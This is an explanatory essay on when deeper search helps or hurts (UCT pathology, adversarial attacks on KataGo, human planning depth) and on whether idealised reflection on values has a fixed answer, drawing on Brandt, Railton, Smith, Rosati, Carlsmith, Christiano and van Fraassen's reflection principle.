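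Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether UCT can also get worse with more search. They built artificial games with only wins and losses and a setting called the critical rate. In a won position, one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a probability equal to the critical rate. When the rate is 0, every move in a won position keeps the win, and when it is 1, only one does, as in the game of three moves.

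For each combination of settings, they generated 500 50-move games and compared UCT's choices after 10 simulations with its choices after up to 100,000. To make the leaf estimates realistic, they drew them from Stockfish's evaluations of winning and losing chess positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices whatever the other settings. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a large exploration bonus, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Deeper search also led to worse choices with ordinary minimax in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

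Averaging is part of the cause, and it can mislead the search even with a perfect evaluator. The next table assumes a critical rate of 1 and two moves in every position. It gives the share of positions that are truly won for the player at each level, both below a winning first move and below a losing one.

| Moves after the first move | Below the winning move | Below the losing move | Difference |
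|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 points |

The rows for 0, 1 and 2 moves match B and A in the game of three moves. The difference halves at every level. A search that explores all moves evenly makes most of its visits at the deepest level, where most of the positions are, so its averages for the two first moves grow closer until the choice between them is random. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT behaves this way if its exploration bonus is large enough, and in their experiments much smaller bonuses also caused pathology. These results complicate Coquelin and Munos's proposal to remedy UCT's slow convergence by exploring more.

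Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to estimate critical rates in chess and see whether real games are this unforgiving. The rate was above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions they sampled. Later in the game, most positions were either very forgiving, with rates below 0.1, or very unforgiving, with rates above 0.9. They classified each position by which side Stockfish favoured and ignored draws. This probably exaggerates the rate in balanced positions, where a harmless move can change which side Stockfish favours. They left open whether UCT's pathology occurs in real games.

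### When a short search is enough

A short search is enough if the estimates at its leaves already rank the moves correctly, and crude estimates can sometimes do this. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how far an agent must look if it judges leaves by acting at random from there on. Suppose it has A actions at each step, looks *k* steps ahead and needs *m* random playouts per leaf to find the best first action reliably. It then needs about

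Aᵏ × m = A^(k + log_A m)

playouts. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which this works. With two actions, looking three steps ahead and running eight playouts per leaf gives 3 + 3 = 6.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 environments from common reinforcement learning benchmarks. Standard learning methods tended to succeed when the action with the best results under random play was also the best under optimal play, and to fail otherwise. The same test works for the three-move game, even though it has two players. Random play by both sides wins more often after B than after A, so a player with enough random playouts would choose B by looking only one move ahead. The value function gives confident estimates, but a player who relies on it chooses A until the search reaches the end of the game.

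Looking further ahead can also do harm if the agent's model of the world is inaccurate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, considered an agent that wants to do well over about T steps but plans over a shorter horizon of H steps. Each horizon equals 1/(1 − g) for some discount factor *g*. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, their bound on what the agent can lose has the form

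T − H + 2cH²,

where *c* measures the error of a model learned from limited experience. The agent loses less by ignoring the future as H grows, but model errors cost it more. If *c* stays fixed, the bound is smallest at H = 1/(4c). With T = 100 and c = 0.01, the best horizon is 25 steps, which limits the loss to 87.5. Planning over all 100 steps gives a bound of 200, twice what the agent could possibly earn. Even 87.5 is a weak guarantee, but the formula shows why less accurate models call for shorter plans. Since *c* shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, it takes about four times as much data to justify planning twice as far.

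This reason to stop early applies to someone planning a career, who has to guess how employers, colleagues and their own interests will change, but not to chess programs, because the rules are an exact model of the game.

Chance can also keep a search shallow. Sokota, Ho and colleagues point out in *Monte Carlo Tree Search With Iteratively Refining State Abstractions* that if an action has infinitely many possible outcomes, ordinary MCTS may never sample the same one twice. Every simulation then adds a new situation one step away instead of extending the search deeper.

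If the leaf values are the true results of following some existing policy, an agent that looks several steps ahead before every action is guaranteed to do at least as well as that policy. This guarantee doesn't cover the player in the game of three moves, because the value function gives 0.75 to the lost position after a2, and no policy has that value from there.

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even with exact values the guarantee can fail if the agent follows the new advice only part of the time. Suppose the first step of a plan costs 1 and the second pays 3. The agent normally never starts, and gives up if it finds itself halfway. Looking two steps ahead recommends taking both steps, for a gain of 2. If the agent follows this advice with probability α at each step, its expected result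 is

α(3α − 1),

which is negative whenever α is between 0 and one third. It then pays for the first step too often without completing the second, much like the professor who agrees to comment on a paper and never does. Looking only one step ahead avoids this, because it never recommends a first step that makes sense only if the agent also changes what it does next.

### Errors that search does not remove

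Playing strength measures how well search works on average. To look for mistakes that search doesn't correct, Wang and colleagues trained adversaries to exploit KataGo. The adversaries played against a fixed copy of the program and could query its network to predict its moves. Training them took less than 15% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. With just 32 simulations of search per move, KataGo was no longer vulnerable. Two passes in a row end the game, so even a short search reaches the actual result.

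The second adversary, which Wang and colleagues called cyclic, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won every game when KataGo used no search, and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which already makes it much stronger than any human. At a million simulations the adversary won 82%, and at ten million, which would take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it won 72%. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of these last two budgets, so the true rate at ten million could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The adversary used 600 simulations per move.

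The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The strategy worked even when the bot received a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

During most of a game against the cyclic adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. Often its estimate didn't reflect the danger until one move before it lost the ring. If the evaluator misjudges the ring in almost every position leading up to the capture, it makes the same mistake at all the leaves of a search that stops before the capture. Search preserves this error because the positions share it, whereas in the simple model of pathology errors are independent and search multiplies them.

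KataGo's estimate might still be accurate for a game against itself, since a copy with the same weakness might also fail to capture the ring. But the estimate would be badly wrong about the chance of beating this opponent or the result of perfect play.

AlphaGo Zero had learned another long tactical pattern, the ladder, only late in its self-play training. A ladder is a sequence of captures that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, and Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero did not.

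KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to fix the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but new adversaries kept finding variations that worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness.

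The table lists how often the cyclic adversaries won. Each version with a defence faced an adversary that the researchers had trained further against it.

| Go program | Its simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | none | 100% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
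| KataGo May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on cyclic positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't rank the defences. Some weaknesses disappeared with more search. After the nine rounds, a separate adversary won 81% of its games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary, which tricked the December 2023 version into giving away two stones, won 91% of its games at 512 simulations and did worse at higher budgets. The cyclic weakness was much more persistent. All the defences increased the compute needed for an attack,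 but none made the program as hard to trick as a human player.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because playing only against similar opponents may never expose some of a program's mistakes. They found that defending against a fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Training against a large enough variety of attacks might therefore work, if someone can reduce the computation needed to find them.

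These failures are consistent with the proofs about unlimited search, since a search that reached every final position would find the capture. But they show that correcting an error can take more than ten million simulations per move, even for a program that ordinarily plays far better than any human. KataGo's confidence was high despite these errors, so it did not indicate that more search was needed.

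### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

It is harder to measure how far people look ahead, because their search isn't visible. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted players' moves with a model that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and explores the most promising lines first. It also overlooks some features at random, as people do. They used the depth of the fitted model's search to measure planning depth.

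Researchers found that stronger players plan further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on phones. They measured planning using a model of how people think, so the finding depends on that model being roughly right. The model also predicted response times and eye movements, which supports it.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*, trained AlphaZero-type agents on the same game. As the agents learned, their planning depth increased and their value functions improved, much as in people. But policy quality contributed most to their playing strength, and the contribution of planning depth shrank late in training.

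The agents searched deeper partly because their policies concentrated on fewer moves. A search of a hundred positions can look two moves ahead if it considers ten moves at each step, but between six and seven moves ahead if it considers only two.

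## Whether reflection on values has a fixed answer

The people and programs that learned four-in-a-row all had the same aim, because the rules determine which positions win. The same is true of chess and Go, and the 2019 claim about "reasonable" algorithms relies on it. Unlimited search can settle on the true values because the rules fix them before the search begins. By contrast, someone who thinks for a year about what to do with their life may find better ways of getting what they want, but may also end up wanting something else.

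### Better estimates and changed ends

Suppose a hospital offers Ines, a nurse, a post as head of her department. She expects the post to do some good for patients, which she scores at 3, and to take away many evenings with her children, which she scores at −4. The total is −1, so she is inclined to decline. She then talks to people who have done the job and learns that it would do twice as much good as she thought. The total is now 6 − 4 = 2, and she should accept. But while thinking it over, she also comes to care twice as much about the evenings, so the total becomes 6 − 8 = −2 and she declines.

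Let U₀ and U₁ be the values she gives to outcomes before and after reflection, and E₀ and E₁ her expectations at those times. The value of accepting, *a*, changes by

E₁[U₁ | a] − E₀[U₀ | a] = (E₁[U₀ | a] − E₀[U₀ | a]) + (E₁[U₁ | a] − E₁[U₀ | a]).

The first bracket is the effect of better information with Ines's old ends held fixed, here +3. The second is the effect of changing her ends, here −4. In chess the second bracket is always zero. Anyone who compared only Ines's first and last answers would see a change of −1 and might think that reflection had done almost nothing.

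The formula assumes that Ines already had definite ends. If she had never asked herself how much the evenings mattered compared with the patients, it may be impossible to say whether reflection doubled the weight she gave the evenings or revealed the weight they had all along. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into one slot in its design. The robot can become much smarter without changing its goal, and anyone can learn the goal by reading the slot. People instead have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, so a fixed answer about what they value has to come from some process that sorts these out.

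### Four accounts of an ideal self

Philosophers looking for a fixed answer often define what is good for a person as what an improved version of that person would want. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds two intuitions behind these theories. The first is that a person's good should depend on something in that person, since otherwise it is unclear why they should care about it. The second is that people judge their own good better when they are better informed.

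Richard Brandt gave an early version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly bringing the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. Someone who wants a career only because of false beliefs about it would lose the desire this way. Brandt allowed only facts and logic into the process, excluding pressure, prestige and moral language, so that the results would not depend on anyone's prior view of what is valuable. His account does not require everyone to end up with the same desires.

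In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person, considering their actual situation, would want them to want it. His example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Railton thought that nothing could be a person's good if it had no appeal to them even when they were rational and aware of it. The informed self has authority over Lonnie because it starts from his own constitution and concerns.

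Michael Smith's account in *The Moral Problem* (1994) also requires agreement between people. It holds that a person has a reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes trying to fit their desires into a justifiable whole. Smith argued that when two people dispute whether there is a reason to do something, they disagree about a single question rather than each reporting what they want. On his account, reasons therefore exist only if all fully rational people would want the same thing in the same circumstances. He was fairly confident that they would, partly because moral argument had helped to end entrenched disagreements, such as the one over slavery.

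Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith justifies neither the claim that reasons require this agreement nor the claim that it is likely. Past agreement is weak evidence for the second claim. The people who came to reject slavery shared many concerns, so we can infer little from their agreement about where people with very different concerns would end up. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his 1994 account of how reasoning can criticise intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) was wrong. He now looks for an answer in the nature of agency.

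Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to the goals of a powerful AI system. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agree. Yudkowsky did not expect agreement about everything and named three difficulties. "Spread" means the prediction has many possible outcomes, "muddle" means a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" means the person today would struggle to understand the result. He wanted people's wishes to block an action more easily than they could bring one about. He intended the procedure only as a start, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

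If rational people would disagree with each other, Smith's theory implies that there are no reasons at all, and Yudkowsky's system would have less to act on. Brandt's and Railton's theories allow such disagreement, but they still require each person's ideal self to give an answer.

### Whether one adviser can compare many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument in detail, and its main steps are:

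1. The informed self must rank all the lives open to a person without error.
2. Some lives contain experiences that nobody can fully understand from a description, so the informed self has to live them.
3. If it lives them one after another and remembers them all, it will not experience the later ones as the person would.
4. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it will judge at different times from different points of view, and its judgements may conflict.
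5. Full information therefore doesn't guarantee a single correct ranking.

An example of the third step is that someone who remembers forty years as a sailor cannot find out what it is like to see the sea for the first time at sixty. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Gwern rejects the demand for a ranking without errors, because any moral theory can go wrong in some strange case and requiring infallibility would rule them all out. Stephen Campbell, whose master's thesis Gwern summarises, imagines an informed self that compares lives in pairs and awards points. Campbell accepts that its ranking will be imprecise, as people's rankings of ice cream flavours are. These replies help someone who treats an informed self as a guide to an independent truth about their good.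 They do less for Railton's theory, in which the informed self's wants determine what is good, so there is no separate correct ranking that its own could fail to match.

In his doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa disputes the second step instead. He argues that the informed self could judge a life from facts about it, without adopting its point of view, because knowing what an experience is like isn't the same as judging how good it is. One reader of Gwern's essay suggested giving up the complete ranking. "Bald" is a useful word even though it has no exact boundary, and a theory of well-being could likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked. The theory would then survive, but reflection would have no fixed answer for those pairs.

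Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks whether the informed self, which she calls an Ideal Advisor, can speak for the person it advises. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes two arguments. One is about the adviser's authority:

1. What is good for a person must connect with what she cares about.
2. To understand all the lives open to her, the adviser may need emotional capacities that she lacks.
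3. The adviser may therefore care about things that don't move her.
4. So what the adviser wants for her need not be her good.

For example, a woman might freely point out her friends' faults. An adviser who understood how this feels to the friends would have to empathise with them, and might want her to be kinder. If the woman has no empathy, the advice may mean nothing to her.

Rosati's other argument is that no such adviser is possible:

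1. Only someone with a certain kind of character can fully appreciate a life of sympathy for others, and only someone with a very different character can fully appreciate a life of resolute insensitivity.
2. An adviser who could become either kind of person would have no character of its own.
3. Without a character of its own, it could not prefer one life to the other.
4. So no adviser can both fully appreciate the two lives and choose between them.

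Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options. Rosati might accept an adviser who knew everything the person herself could know, as she speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions" in which someone is calm and has the available information. These conditions are close to the few hours at a desk that Christiano first suggested for his imagined overseer. Limiting the adviser's knowledge in this way keeps the adviser recognisable, but the answer may then depend on how much information the adviser gets.

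Rosati also argues that full-information theories identify a person with their current motives, and so can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals for themselves are part of their motives. If the tactless woman already wishes she were kinder, the empathetic adviser's advice reflects a motive she already has. But if she has no such wish, Beaulieu's reply doesn't answer Rosati's objection.

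Another option is to stop asking one adviser to compare the lives. According to *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, what matters is how a person feels about a life while leading it, not how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. This avoids relying on Rosati's adviser, which has no character of its own. But a person might be glad of either life once they were living it, in which case knowing that they would be glad doesn't tell them which to choose.

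### From example to adviser

In a review of Smith's 1995 article, Overton (1996) distinguishes two ways a person could use their fully rational self. They could follow its example by doing what it would do, or they could follow the advice it would give to someone in their actual state of mind. Smith defends following the advice because of a case he took from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. His fully rational self would be calm and would walk over to shake hands. If the actual player walked over, he would hit his opponent, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court.

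Like an actualist advising Professor Procrastinate, this adviser takes the person's predictable failings into account. Railton's definition already worked this way, since his informed self decides what it would want the actual person to want. The change answers a simple version of Rosati's worry, because an adviser who loves chocolate can still advise someone who hates it to skip dessert. But it doesn't answer her deeper question of why a person should care about an adviser with different concerns.

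Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, thinks the example model can handle Smith's objections. He also argues that the more the theory relies on advice, the less it explains the connection between reasons and motivation that Smith wanted to preserve. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues instead that the connection remains, because a good adviser has to take so much of the actual person's psychology into account. Both are partly right about the squash player. The advice to leave the court depends on his temper, but knowing that his calm self would give it may not get him to leave.

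*Good advice and rational action* (2000) objects that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise, and take advice only from other people. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self should not want a person to acquire a desire that would be irrational for them, so what it can reasonably want them to want is limited by the information it could reliably convey to them. This adds a problem for results that Yudkowsky would call distant. An AI system might correctly predict what someone's informed self would want, and still be unable to give the person a reason they could understand for wanting it.

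### Many processes with different results

In a 2005 passage that a reader quoted in the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, David Enoch compares idealising someone's attitudes to looking after a watch. People keep the battery charged because the watch could otherwise show the wrong time. They would have no reason to do this if the time were whatever the watch showed. Someone who believes that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes can likewise treat reflection as a way to find out what is valuable. Brandt and Railton can't do the same, because in their theories the idealised attitudes determine what is good.

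Sobel (2009) discusses this challenge in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. One of his examples is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. She seems to want the happy marriage she imagines, and better information would show her that marrying him wouldn't give her that. This is a good reason to correct her beliefs about her options, but Enoch asks in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* why a theory that derives values from people's responses should privilege some responses over others. Ideal-self theories often go beyond correcting beliefs, since the ideal self may also be more empathetic or lack desires that the person wishes they didn't have. Carlsmith gives eight examples of reflection improving someone's values and notes that only one, about a man who mistakes a robot for a conscious puppy, is a straightforward case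 of acting on a false belief.

Carlsmith's own argument starts from the view that what a person should value depends on their idealised attitudes. It can be put in five steps:

1. No independent truth about value determines which process of idealisation is correct.
2. Some restriction is necessary, because with enough brainwashing a person could come to value anything.
3. The restriction must come from facts about the world, the person's actual attitudes or their idealised attitudes.
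4. The facts leave many processes open. Actual attitudes conflict and may themselves be mistaken. Idealised attitudes presuppose a process, and many bad processes would produce someone who approves of them.
5. So nothing picks out one process as the right one, and different processes may give different results.

The order in which someone learns things can be enough to change the result of their reflection. Suppose a person's concern for others is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A novel in praise of self-interest lowers it to 0.2 in any reader who starts below 0.6, and has no effect on anyone else. A report on a famine raises it by 0.3. If the person reads the novel first, their concern falls to 0.2 and then returns to 0.5. If they read the report first, it rises to 0.8, and the novel then has no effect. They have read both texts in either case, so the difference is not due to missing information.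 In chess, by contrast, a position's minimax value does not depend on the order of the moves that led to it, provided the history relevant to the repetition rules is the same.

Asking people who reflected by different routes which route was better doesn't help much, because each may be content with the values they now have. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain that is determined to fill the world with intricate machines. It can't explain their appeal to him, and it regards a world of happy puppies as a terrible mistake. It may have understood something important or gone wrong along the way, and he can't tell which from its confidence.

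Carlsmith considers two replies. The many processes may converge, as Smith hoped different people's would. If they don't, their results may still have enough in common to be useful. Many of his possible ideal selves seem unlikely to want to devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can confidently rule that out. Where the selves disagree about serious options, a vote may not settle the matter. For example, three ideal versions of one person could rank three careers so that each career loses to another by two votes to one.

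| Ideal version | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | research | medicine | politics |
| Two | medicine | politics | research |
| Three | politics | research | medicine |

When the three versions vote on each pair of options, research beats medicine, medicine beats politics, and politics beats research, each by two votes to one. A different voting rule might produce a winner, but someone has to choose the rule. If all three versions also rank eating bricks last, any sensible rule will exclude it.

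Some people think it makes sense to bet on convergence anyway. If the processes of reflection agree, a person who ignores them misses the answer, and if they don't agree, a person loses nothing by following one of them. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that a person with firm convictions might give up something they consider worth fighting for because one fairly arbitrary process led elsewhere. So the bet is best for people who are still unsure what they value.

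Carlsmith concludes that a person can take advice from the ideal selves but doesn't have to follow it. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. He thinks that people partly create their values by making such choices, and that more information will not always settle which choice to make.

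### Christiano's "actual preferences"

In the 2019 discussion of strategy-stealing, Christiano called it a debatable hypothesis that a person's actual preferences are what they would say they are after reflection. The hypothesis could fail if the person became selfish on reflection and opposed what they care about now. It could also fail for any particular process of reflection, and perhaps no process would succeed. He still thought that some idealised process of reflection was the best mechanism we could hope to find, because "whatever else we might do" to capture actual preferences could become part of it.

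The argument is correct in a limited sense. Let q(M) measure how well a method M captures someone's actual preferences. For any method M, there is a process of reflection R that consists of running M and accepting its answer, so q(R) = q(M). Therefore, no method can be better than every process of reflection. But this would be true even if the best method captured the person's preferences very badly. The argument also counts any procedure as reflection, so we can't use it to judge whether thinking is better than the alternatives.

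There may also be no best process of reflection. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, then wonders why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or more checks on each step. If the *n*th process in such a series scored 1 − 1/n, every process would have a better successor. This would do little harm in practice, since one could stop at a high score. It matters more if a person's values are defined as the output of the best process, because they would then be undefined.

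Another difficulty is that someone has to recognise the better method and add it. In Christiano's example, a person becomes selfish on reflection. Letting the person as they are now veto the results is an obvious safeguard, but once they have become selfish they may see no reason to add it. The designers can include the veto from the start, but they must then rely on their own judgement that it will improve the process, before any reflection has taken place. The veto also works only while the present person can understand what they are vetoing.

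The score q also depends on there being actual preferences to capture. Christiano defined these as the preferences he would most want an AI system to satisfy. If he chooses them using his present preferences, the choice will reflect their mistakes, but if he uses his preferences on reflection, he again has to decide which process of reflection to use. He acknowledged that there was no real ground-truth definition.

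A comment under Carlsmith's essay, apparently by Christiano, takes the more modest position that an idealised self's judgement is a useful guide to what is good but doesn't work as a definition. People could improve their situation in small steps, first removing urgent dangers such as extinction, and let each improved version choose the next step. According to the comment, this guide will probably stop being useful after a few steps, when the obvious problems are gone and hard questions about value remain. So absorbing better methods into reflection is a sensible way to improve it, but doesn't guarantee that reflection leads to a single answer.

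### What "reasonable" would mean for values

A reasonable search in chess needs, among other things, correct scores for finished games, which the rules supply. A person reflecting on their values can gather accurate information and weigh each consideration, but they have no comparable rules for scoring a finished life.

Agreement between ways of reflecting could partly take the place of those scores. Let P be the set of processes that a person accepts as fair, and let Vₚ(a) be the value that process *p* would eventually give to action *a*. Reflection settles that *a* is better than *b* if

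Vₚ(a) > Vₚ(b) for every *p* in P.

If the reflection processes a person accepts as reasonable disagree about which of two options is better, reflection leaves the choice open. A process is reasonable to the extent that its conclusions don't depend on accidents, such as which book the person read first. Excluding more processes lets reflection settle more comparisons, but the answers then depend on the person's reasons for excluding them.

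Manipulation is hard to exclude. Carlsmith considers a test that counts against any influence that would have worked regardless of its content, such as an orator who can convince people of anything. The test would also count against attachment to one's home town, since someone who grew up elsewhere would have become attached to a different town. And it would miss a manipulative message that works for only one conclusion.

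The chess comparison works best for questions about means. Whether the new post would let Ines help more patients is a question about the hospital, and it has an answer even if she can't find it. Thinking longer may not help if her information is poor, but it doesn't change what she is trying to estimate.

Only some questions about risk have a fixed answer. A founder's estimate of the chance that a new business will fail can be more accurate or less accurate, but the founder must also decide how much risk to accept. In chess, the scoring determines how much risk is worth taking, but there is no scoring rule for whether a secure job is worth as much as an even chance of a brilliant career or a ruined one.

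Some trade-offs turn out to be about how best to reach a single goal. A parent torn between higher pay and shorter hours may want both for the sake of the family, and can try to find out which would help the family more. Ines's choice between her patients and her evenings at home is different because she values each for its own sake. If several fair ways of thinking weigh them differently, there may be no further fact about the hospital or her children that shows which weighting is correct.

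Ends are the least like chess, although learning a fact can still lead someone to give one up. The man with the robot puppy stops caring about its happiness when he learns that it feels nothing. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a woman would give up a cause if she realised that she supports it only to impress a friend. Both would give up an end because of something else they care about. Someone with complete information and consistent desires could still want only paperclips, and on Brandt's and Railton's theories further reflection would not show that person to be mistaken.

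## What limited reflection does to preferences

Even if long reflection has no single end point, people still have to make decisions after an evening or a week of thought. They can then ask how their current opinion should relate to the one they expect to hold after thinking more.

Suppose Tomas has just looked round a cottage. He scores buying it at 10, where 0 means staying in his flat as it is. But he knows himself, and expects that after a week's thought he will score it at either 8 or 2, with equal probability. The average is 5. If he trusts the judgement he will have next week, he shouldn't wait until then to lower his score. He already has reason to think that 10 is too high, and his best estimate today is 5. In general,

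V_now = E[V_later],

where V_now is today's estimate and E[V_later] is the average of the estimates he might reach later, each weighted by its probability.

Tomas can satisfy this condition and still expect to change his mind, since he is sure his score will move from 5 to either 8 or 2. But he can't expect it to rise or fall on average. Similarly, if a chess program's scores for captures reliably fall when it searches a few moves deeper, the scores are too high, and its programmers could lower them without any extra search.

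### The reflection principle

Philosophers first discussed this condition for beliefs. Let C₀(A) be a person's credence in a claim A now, meaning their degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C₁(A) be their credence at some later time. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle he called Reflection:

C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r.

On the supposition that they will later believe A to degree *r*, a person should believe A to degree *r* now. Their credence today should therefore equal the expected value of their later credence. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives an example in which a person will have a credence of 0.6 if they learn that a certain claim is true and 0.2 if they learn that it is false. If they think the two outcomes equally likely, their credence today should be 0.4.

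Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who violates a rule will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Take a voter who thinks there is an even chance that a campaign will persuade her that a new bridge will open on time. If it does, her credence will be 0.9. But she doesn't regard being persuaded as evidence about the bridge, so even supposing that it happens, she puts the chance at 0.5. A bookmaker can offer her three deals, each of which she considers fair when she makes it:

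1. Today she sells him, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge opens on time. They cancel the sale if the campaign fails to persuade her.
2. Today she also bets 20 cents, at even odds, that the campaign will persuade her.
3. If it does persuade her, she buys the ticket back for 90 cents.

If the campaign succeeds, she loses 40 cents on the ticket and wins 20 cents on the side bet. If it fails, she loses the side bet. She ends up 20 cents poorer in either case.

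The voter's attitude to the campaign nevertheless seems sensible. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of case where following van Fraassen's principle would be foolish. One, from David Christensen, concerns a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take it should not become 99% confident now. In another, from William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti knows they will later forget this dinner and remember only that they have spaghetti on 10% of evenings. They should still be sure they are eating spaghetti now.

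Briggs shows that Reflection does hold for people who are certain that they will receive only true evidence and will update on it by the standard rule of probability. Everyone else should correct for the error they expect:

C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r − D_r,

where D_r is the amount by which they expect a later credence of *r* to be too high. Patrick Maher's example of Persi, an eloquent magician, shows how this works. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but if he says "heads" you will be completely convinced. There is a 10% chance that he is guessing, and half of his guesses are wrong, so you expect your later credence of 1 to be too high by 0.05. Supposing that he will convince you, your credence in heads should now be 0.95.

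Briggs also explains why the voter's losing bets don't show that she is irrational. Believing both A and not-A is incoherent, but someone who believes that they hold contradictory beliefs is only doubting themselves, and may be right to. The voter likewise suspects that she will change her mind without good evidence. It isn't irrational for her to foresee this, even though a bookmaker could exploit it.

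The same correction works for values:

V_now = E[V_later] − E[D],

where D is the part of the later estimate that the person now regards as an error. If Tomas thinks that a week of worrying about money will make him underrate the cottage by 2 on average, then D averages −2, and he should score the cottage at 5 + 2 = 7 today.

Errors are harder to identify when the person's ends may change. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at a university where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, and who expects to become 90% confident there that God exists. The agnostic may see this change as bad influence, education, or a mixture of both. Someone who expects a job in a bank to make them care less about charity can see that change in the same ways. They should keep their present concern for charity if they think the job would corrupt them, but should already care a little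 less if they think it would cure them of naivety. The formula makes their valuation consistent with their present opinion of the change, but doesn't establish whether that opinion is right.

### Bounded and ideal reasoners

A person can follow Reflection on average without expecting to reason perfectly. Briggs discusses "Rational Joe", a character invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who expects to overrate his evidence as often as he underrates it. He expects these errors to cancel out, so his credence today still equals his expected later credence.

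Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel out. Zollman and Dorst describe someone who will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads, but won't change their credence if it lands tails. Their credence in heads is 0.5 today, but their expected later credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Ordinary deliberation can go wrong in the same way. If a buyer looks for reasons to like a house, and finding one would make them keener but finding none wouldn't make them less keen, they can expect to end up keener than they are now. They can correct for this in advance, or learn to treat a failed search as evidence against the house.

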